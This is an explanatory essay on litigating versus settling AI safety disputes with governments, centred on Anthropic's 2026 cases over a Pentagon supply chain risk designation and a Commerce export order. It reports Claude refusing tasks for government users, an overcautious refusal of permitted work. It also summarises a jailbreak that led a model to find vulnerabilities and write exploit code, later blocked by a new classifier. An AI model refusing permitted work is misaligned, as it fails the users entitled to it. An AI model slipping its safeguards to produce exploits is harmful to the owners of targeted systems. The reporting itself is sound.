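# When to Litigate and When to Settle AI Safety Disputes with Governments

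## What a court ruling and a settlement each leave behind

An AI safety dispute with a government is a disagreement between a government and an AI developer, user or campaign group over what limits apply to an AI system and who sets them. Whoever disagrees with the government can ask a court to rule on the dispute or can negotiate a settlement. The practical result for the two sides may be the same either way, such as a model going back on sale or a contract resuming. But a ruling can affect the legal position of people who took no part in the case, whichever side wins, while a settlement normally binds only those who made it.

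AI safety disputes with governments can begin when a developer's contracts forbid certain uses of its model and a military customer refuses to buy on those terms. They can also begin when a government orders a developer to withhold a model from foreign customers, or from everyone. Regulators may demand information, by subpoena or otherwise, about how a company tests its systems and what has gone wrong with them. A developer or another government may also ask a court to strike down a law on AI.

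Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense are in a dispute over limits on military use. In February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which shuts the supplier out of some or all government work. Two courts have since ruled in opposite directions, and their rulings carry different weight. In August a federal trial judge in California held that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that rested on a different rule, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

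### How far a ruling reaches

A court that decides a case issues a judgment and, usually, an opinion. The judgment states the outcome, for example that the agency must lift its ban or that the lawsuit fails, and it binds the parties. The opinion gives the judge's reasons, which may become precedent. Later courts must follow a binding precedent and may follow a persuasive one. Precedent binds judges and not the public, but this makes little difference to a developer weighing its own lawsuit, because the developer already knows how a judge bound by the precedent will have to decide.

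The American federal courts have three levels, and the force of an opinion depends on which level issued it. The 94 district courts, the lowest level, hold trials, and their opinions can persuade other judges but not bind them. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a standard treatise for the rule that a district judge's decision does not bind judges in other districts, other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case. Anthropic won its California case in a district court, so another judge in the same district could rule against a different developer on the same legal question. A federal agency that loses one case can also argue the same point again elsewhere against someone new.

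Thirteen courts of appeals sit above the district courts. Most cover a group of states, known as a circuit, and three judges usually hear each appeal as a panel. Judge Toby Heytens, writing for the Fourth Circuit, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina, explained that a panel's published opinion on a legal issue binds every later panel and every district court in the circuit unless the Supreme Court or the full appeals court displaces it. Other circuits may disagree, so the same federal statute can mean one thing in Virginia and another in California until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. The D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Anthropic, covers only the capital, but Congress directs many lawsuits against federal agencies to that court, so its opinions on government power have influence beyond the city.

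That rule covers only published decisions. Appeals courts decide many cases in short unpublished decisions that don't bind later courts, so a party can win its appeal outright without setting a precedent. A panel of the Eighth Circuit held in 2000 that the Constitution forbids this practice, reasoning that judges who exercise judicial power must make law in every case. Kozinski (2001), in *Hart v. Massanari*, rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. He wrote that the publication rules simply let a panel decide whether its ruling will bind later panels and the circuit's lower courts.

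Supreme Court decisions on federal law bind every other court in the country. The Court can overrule itself, but it asks for more than a belief that the earlier decision was wrong. *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (Murrill, 2018), a study for Congress's research service, lists the factors the justices have weighed: the quality of the old reasoning, whether lower courts can apply the rule, its fit with related decisions, changes in how people understand the facts, and how far people have come to rely on it. Murrill found the outcome hard to predict, partly because the Court has never said how much each factor counts. Overruling can take decades. In 2018 the Court overturned a 1977 decision about public employees' union fees.

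The US Supreme Court is more willing to overrule its readings of the Constitution than its readings of statutes, because Congress can correct a misread statute by passing a new one. But only the Court or a constitutional amendment can undo a constitutional ruling, so litigating on free speech grounds can bring a developer a more durable win or loss than arguing over the wording of a procurement law. The strength of precedent also varies among British courts. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales normally follows its own earlier decisions, while the UK Supreme Court may depart from its own but rarely does.

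### Holdings and passing remarks

Only the holding of a binding opinion binds later judges. The holding is the part of the ruling that the court needed to decide the case. The rest is *obiter dictum*, a remark made in passing, which later judges may find persuasive but are free to ignore.

In *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950), a dispute over price controls, the U.S. Supreme Court said its "established practice" was to order vacatur when an appeal became moot before it was decided. Vacatur cancels a lower court's judgment, or an agency's decision, so that it no longer has legal effect. Litigants relied on the Court's statement for more than forty years. When a mortgage lender invoked it in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), a unanimous Court answered that the statement was dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case. In 1950 the justices had needed to say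 only that the losing party should have asked for vacatur, not whether it would have received it.

Kozel observes in *The Scope of Precedent* that lower courts regularly follow the Supreme Court's broad pronouncements, whether or not those were necessary to the result. He argues that the textbook line between holding and dictum cannot account for what judges do. The justices themselves disagree about where the line falls. In *Camreta*, the Ninth Circuit had found that two Oregon officials violated the Constitution by interviewing a nine-year-old girl at her school without a warrant or her parents' consent. It also found them immune from damages because no earlier case had made the violation clear, and they would have won on that ground alone. Justice Elena Kagan, for the majority, described the constitutional finding as "no mere dictum" because it created law that officials would have to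 obey. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, objected that the practice turned dictum into precedent.

The girl's family received no money from the two officials, but the finding led Oregon to rewrite its legal advice to child protection workers across the state. A party that cares more about the rule than about compensation might well consider that a victory.

### How a ruling loses its force

A preliminary injunction is a temporary court order that stops an action, such as a ban on a company's products, until the court decides the case. The judge grants it largely by predicting who will win and what harm would occur in the meantime, and those predictions may be wrong.

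The losing side can appeal a final judgment, and if it loses before an appeals panel, it can ask for en banc rehearing, a second hearing before all the court's judges or, in the largest appeals courts, a bigger panel (U.S. Courts, *En banc*). Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit for en banc rehearing on 13 October 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that a panel's decision may not be final.

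A case can also become moot before the courts finish deciding it. This happens when nothing remains for the court to remedy, and the court must then dismiss the case. *Camreta* became moot because the girl had moved to Florida and was months from her eighteenth birthday, so no Oregon official would ever interview her at school again. Because chance had prevented a decision on the remaining official's appeal, the Supreme Court vacated the constitutional finding against him. The Oregon Department of Justice (2011), in *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case*, told the public that the finding "no longer has any legal effect". That is correct as to binding force, but a vacated opinion can still persuade. Kozinski acknowledged this about the Eighth Circuit decision he was rejecting, which the Eighth Circuit had itself vacated.

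Settlement also moots a case, but it usually leaves the lower court's ruling in place. In *Bonner Mall*, the lender lost in the appeals court, persuaded the Supreme Court to take the case, and then settled. It asked the justices to vacate the ruling against it. They refused because the lender had chosen to give up its appeal and because precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants". The Court said that only exceptional circumstances would justify vacatur after a settlement, and that a clause in the agreement calling for it would not be enough. A developer that loses, appeals and then settles with the government should therefore expect the ruling against it to stand.

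Someone with an interest in a case but no part in it may file an amicus brief, a written argument addressed to the court. OpenStax's *American Government 3e* translates the Latin as "friend of the court". The filer can warn the judges about consequences that the parties overlook, but cannot stop the parties from settling. In *Bonner Mall*, a dispute over a shopping centre in Idaho, the US government filed such a brief in support of the lender. Although it had no stake in the mall, it had a considerable stake in the rule on vacatur because it is a party to a great many lawsuits.

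### What an agreement binds

A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding who was right. It is legally a contract that binds those who sign it for as long as they specify, and a later developer with the same complaint cannot claim its benefits. An agency also cannot use a settlement to limit Congress's power to change the underlying law.

A federal court that dismisses a case because the parties have settled does not automatically keep the power to enforce the settlement. Justice Scalia explained in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co. of America* (1994) that the judge can keep that power by writing the terms into the dismissal order or expressly retaining jurisdiction, in some cases only with the parties' consent. Otherwise a complaint about a broken settlement belongs in state court, unless a federal court has some separate ground to hear it. Parness and Walker write in *Enforcing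 Settlements in Federal Civil Actions* that a federal court may also be able to enforce a settlement that is closely tied to the facts of the original claim, or one it needs to enforce in order to do its work. Enforcing a settlement against the federal government is harder, because the government has not consented to ordinary contract suits in state courts, and the specialist court that hears most large contract claims against it mainly awards money. Damages may be a poor substitute for a developer that wanted a promise about how soldiers will use its model.

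A consent decree avoids much of this trouble because the judge enters the parties' agreed terms as a court order, and a party who breaks them risks being held in contempt. The decree lasts until its term runs out or the court ends it, and either side can ask the judge to modify it if the facts or the law have changed significantly. Because it binds a government agency even when the agency's leadership changes, it is the most durable form of agreement available and the one officials have most reason to resist. It still creates no precedent, because the judge approves the agreement without deciding the underlying legal question.

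A dispute can also end in an informal accommodation, as when an official lets a demand lapse, or an agency issues reassuring guidance while the company quietly adjusts its product. Such an arrangement can take an afternoon to make and may suit both sides for years. But unless it amounts to a contract, nobody can enforce it, and a new official can drop it without giving a reason.

| Outcome | Whom it binds | Published reasons | How it comes undone |
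|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment won | The government, in its dealings with the winner; later courts too, if the opinion is binding precedent | Usually | The government wins on appeal or at an en banc rehearing; a higher court overrules the decision; Congress rewrites the statute |
| Judgment lost | The party that lost; later courts on the same terms, so others in its position meet the same rule | Usually | The loser wins on appeal or at a rehearing, or persuades Congress to act; settling during the appeal normally leaves the ruling in place |
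| Court settlement | Those who signed; a consent decree adds the threat of contempt | No, though the terms may be public | The term expires or the parties renegotiate; a judge can modify a consent decree |
| Informal deal | Usually nobody, as a matter of law | No | Either side changes its mind |

Choosing between a ruling and a settlement is hard because the worst result of each falls partly on other people. Before a court rules, every developer can argue that the law is on its side, and the government has to consider that a judge might agree. A binding loss deprives all developers of that argument and the pressure it put on the government, which can leave them worse off than if nobody had sued. A week after the D.C. Circuit decided against Anthropic, the technology trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision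 had widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors in general less certain of where they stood. If Anthropic had settled instead, those contractors would have kept their arguments, but they would have had no ruling to cite, no claim to the same terms, and possibly no way to find out what the terms were.

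## A dispute taken to court: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic nearly settled with the Department of Defense instead of suing it. The dispute began in autumn 2025 as an argument over contract terms, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts on 4 March 2026, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits five days later. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out a history, most of which neither side contested. The order and most of the other court papers use the name the Department adopted in 2025, the Department of War.

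### How the negotiation failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic imposed usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a model. It gave military customers more freedom than commercial ones, including permission for offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic relied on the customer's promise to follow these restrictions, because it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

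In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months trading emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

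According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Department could phone them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but Michael took it as a claim to an "approval role" in military operations and later cited it as a reason for calling the company a risk.

The argument soon became public. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the Department's AI contracts. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused,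 he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it had six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive ordering the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbidding any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised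 the ban on commercial activity.

The paperwork followed on Monday 2 March, when Michael wrote a four-page memorandum that described Anthropic as a "hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The government later argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. Lin thought instead that officials had been pursuing a private deal while publicly punishing the company, and that nobody who believed Michael's memorandum could have written his email.

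It is unclear why no deal followed. On 4 March the news site The Information published what it described as an internal memo, in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon contract "safety theater". Its publication probably made a deal harder to reach. Even a signed contract would have resolved only part of the dispute, because the President's order covered every agency and Michael could not withdraw it. Still, Michael's email suggests that the two sides were much closer on the text than their public statements implied.

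### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth had invoked two statutes, which Congress had assigned to different courts for review. Section 3252 of Title 10 grew out of a concern in 2010 that foreign saboteurs could reach military systems through their suppliers. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statutes define a supply chain risk in similar language, but the small differences mattered a great deal in court.

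| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of a federal agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
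| Warning to the supplier | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

The 2018 Act sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and bars every other court from hearing them, as Judge Gregory Katsas explained in that court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A supplier has 60 days from the notice to file, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Section 3252 contains no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge the designation under that section in its home district court, using the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which judges review agency actions. It could also challenge the two social media directives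 in the same case.

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It had to win both to return to defence work, because either designation alone was enough to keep Claude out of the Department's sensitive systems.

### The California case

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended the directives and the section 3252 designation, and restored the position as it stood before the posts of 27 February. It did not require the Department to buy Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for an emergency order to suspend the injunction. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to hold the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

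On 27 August Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the parties do not dispute any fact that matters. Anthropic won four of its five claims.

Anthropic's free speech claim was that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the dispute was over a contract, and that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the designation even if the company had said nothing in public.

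Lin did not accept this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Department praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances, and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. In their posts, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. Even Michael, in his memorandum, wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". When Lin asked at the hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

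Anthropic's second successful claim concerned due process, the constitutional rule that the government must normally give notice and a chance to object before it takes away a legal right. Anthropic lost its right to compete for federal contracts on 27 February. Lin thought an earlier hearing might have changed the result, because the Department's main fear rested on a technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot reach it and the model cannot change by itself. The government had no evidence to the contrary and eventually abandoned the point.

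The third claim was that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252. Lin read the words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The Department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment. Michael had written it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

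The fourth claim was against the agencies that had cut Anthropic off on the President's order. The company won against nine of them, including the Defense, Treasury and State departments. It lost against five others, including NASA, whose steps looked only provisional. It conceded that four more had done nothing.

Anthropic lost its claim that the President had no constitutional or statutory power to issue the order. Lin ruled that the company had supported this argument with little more than passing references to procurement law. The loss made little difference to Anthropic, since the judge had already found the order retaliatory and could stop the agencies from carrying it out. But it limits how much her judgment can help a supplier that receives a similar order without having criticised anyone.

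Lin cancelled the designation and Hegseth's directive and decided to issue a permanent injunction. She refused the government a seven-day pause, remarking that it had complied with the temporary order for five months without identifying any harm. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) thought the case showed the trouble officials cause when they combine flimsy security allegations with hostile social media posts. The posts gave Anthropic's lawyers unusually direct evidence of motive, and a more careful administration would have left less of it.

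### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on, and the court refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online record of the case, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. But the court agreed to hear the case quickly.

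For the next few months, both courts' temporary rulings were in effect. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not for the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude except for Pentagon work.

Fifteen amicus briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The briefs for Anthropic came from groups that included Catholic theologians, retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The court still ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one.

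The main question was whether a company "manipulates" its product by openly limiting it. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided that it does. As CCIA describes the opinion, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires deceit. Anthropic controls how Claude operates by training it, and some of that training makes Claude decline tasks. On this reading, Anthropic posed a statutory risk whether or not it meant harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions". He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

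The D.C. Circuit majority then considered whether the Department had enough evidence, and said that judges owed it more deference because the decision involved national security. The majority noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

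Lin had looked at similar evidence and found almost nothing in it. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, but Amodei had since told the Department that the company did not object. These accounts are compatible because the incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but fair evidence that a commander might not know in advance what Claude would refuse to do. Lin looked for signs of sabotage because section 3252 required them, while the majority in Washington needed only the uncertainty.

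Anthropic argued that Hegseth had falsely claimed urgency to avoid giving notice. The majority answered that any procedural mistake was harmless error, meaning it made no difference to the result. The Department had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. Since Anthropic had failed to persuade him, the majority reasoned, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

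This reasoning is hard to accept in full. An official who has publicly announced a "final" decision, as Hegseth had, is under pressure to defend it, so a hearing held beforehand might go differently. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit itself had declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference for Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Even so, winning on notice alone might have achieved little. Lin pointed out that in *Hesai* and two earlier cases the court had returned faulty designations to the officials without cancelling them.

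The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation, but found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. The two courts do disagree on this point. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because that section's definition was narrower, but Hegseth's motive is a question of fact whose answer does not depend on which statute he cited.

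Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so should cover only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She concluded that Congress had not meant the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. The Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that she found Anthropic did fall within the definition.

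Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", which does suggest that Congress wanted a broader law. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" goes well beyond that change. Developers train virtually all commercial language models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them would meet the definition. A supplier's remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available, but the court largely trusted the Department on both points.

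### The government's best case

The government did not need to show that Anthropic was malicious. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical tool keeps control over some of its lawful military uses. Thayer, whose brief was the only one on the government's side in Washington, agreed that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said in April that operational control belonged to the President and the Department, not to a technology company. Elected governments normally decide how to fight wars, and Congress can forbid autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

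Buying AI also gives the government a reason for concern that an ordinary weapons contract does not. Anthropic trains its values into Claude as well as writing them into contracts, and it keeps releasing new versions. Its lawyers stressed that an installed model cannot change. Katsas replied that the Department would need the new versions, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Department told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments.

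There are good replies to this. The Department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model and decide when to install it. Those tests use sample prompts and can miss rare behaviour, but so can tests of any other company's model. Government lawyers conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The government's conduct also casts doubt on its fears. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before he declared it a danger. By mid-April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new cybersecurity model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

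These replies refute the claim that Anthropic was a peculiar threat. They are weaker against the simpler claim that an army should be able to insist on unrestricted tools, and nobody in either case denied that the Department could stop buying Claude. The Department wanted to use the statutes to remove Claude from its contractors' work too. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules already dealt with risky subcontractors. The majority in Washington accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to checking every contractor's use of the model. The designation therefore made a practical difference to contractors' work, which is also where the government's argument for needing it is strongest.

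### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". In the weeks before the injunction, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role.

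The government did not rebut these figures, but they are forecasts by an interested party, based on the presidential order and the boycott both staying in force. Lin stopped both within a month. The section 4713 exclusion is narrower and probably costs Anthropic much less than the estimate.

It is harder to tell whether refusing the Pentagon's terms also won Anthropic customers. The government argued that the label had done no harm, citing a rise in the company's valuation and reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting Anthropic during that period. Growth would also be poor evidence of a benefit because demand for AI was rising generally and Anthropic had just announced a powerful new model. The amicus briefs are clearer evidence of goodwill, since they came from investors and workers at competing laboratories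 as well as from campaigners. Such goodwill can help a company recruit and sell, though the effect would be hard to quantify.

### Where the cases stand and whom they bind

Anthropic argues in its October petition for en banc rehearing that the panel gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. The Pentagon declined to comment. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the full court had not announced a decision and the section 4713 exclusion remained in force.

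As of late November, the government was not known to have appealed Lin's August judgment. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's earlier appeal of the March injunction to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule, but the final judgment has made that appeal largely moot. If the government does not appeal the judgment, the section 3252 designation will stay cancelled.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling affects other suppliers much more than Lin's does. Lin's judgment binds the agencies she ruled against in their dealings with Anthropic, but her reasoning is only persuasive in anyone else's case. The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 is binding precedent, and no other circuit can adopt a different one because Congress allows no other court to hear these challenges. The majority's definition will therefore apply to suppliers nationwide unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes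 it.

A future defense secretary who wants to exclude a supplier has little reason to rely on section 3252, with its reference to adversaries, when section 4713 is available and the court that reviews it has already approved its use. The heads of civilian agencies can use section 4713 too, so a health or tax department could in principle make the same demand Hegseth made.

A developer can still campaign for limits on military AI, since both courts agreed that the Constitution protects that speech. But writing the same limits into a government contract and refusing to remove them is now much more dangerous. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic had described its lawsuit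 as a defence of every federal contractor whose views the government disliked. Those contractors can now cite the California opinion on retaliation as persuasive authority, but the government gained a binding rule from Anthropic's defeat in Washington.

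## Disputes settled by agreement: the 2026 export order and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

While its lawsuits over the designation were pending, Anthropic had a second dispute with the government, and this time it negotiated rather than sued. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models. Both models were back in use by 1 July. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had made a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic.

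### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic supplied it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger protections, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

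Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks.

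Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

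The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's letter gave no technical details to compare with it. When members of Congress later questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, he said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global, he explained that other parts of the Department make such assessments.

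The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions officials' concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

### How the order ended

Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. The letter did not mention Fable 5, but on 30 June the Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next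 day, but only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stops more of users' harmless requests during ordinary coding and passes them to an older model. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic's account lists no promise from the government in return, such as a warning before the next order.

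Anthropic also prepared for another order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. That data might let it exclude foreign users without shutting out Americans.

The government lifted the order after 18 days. The designation cases took more than five months to reach a final judgment in California and more than six to reach a decision in Washington. But Lin had granted a preliminary injunction only 17 days after Anthropic sued, so a court can sometimes give temporary relief as fast as a negotiation. In June, however, Anthropic had much less chance of getting an injunction.

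Anthropic also had commercial reasons to avoid another fight. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

### What a lawsuit could have argued

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through published rules. It can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS had often used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

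Anthropic's most direct argument would have been that using a model is not an export. Under BIS rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Claude only sends and receives text, and never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

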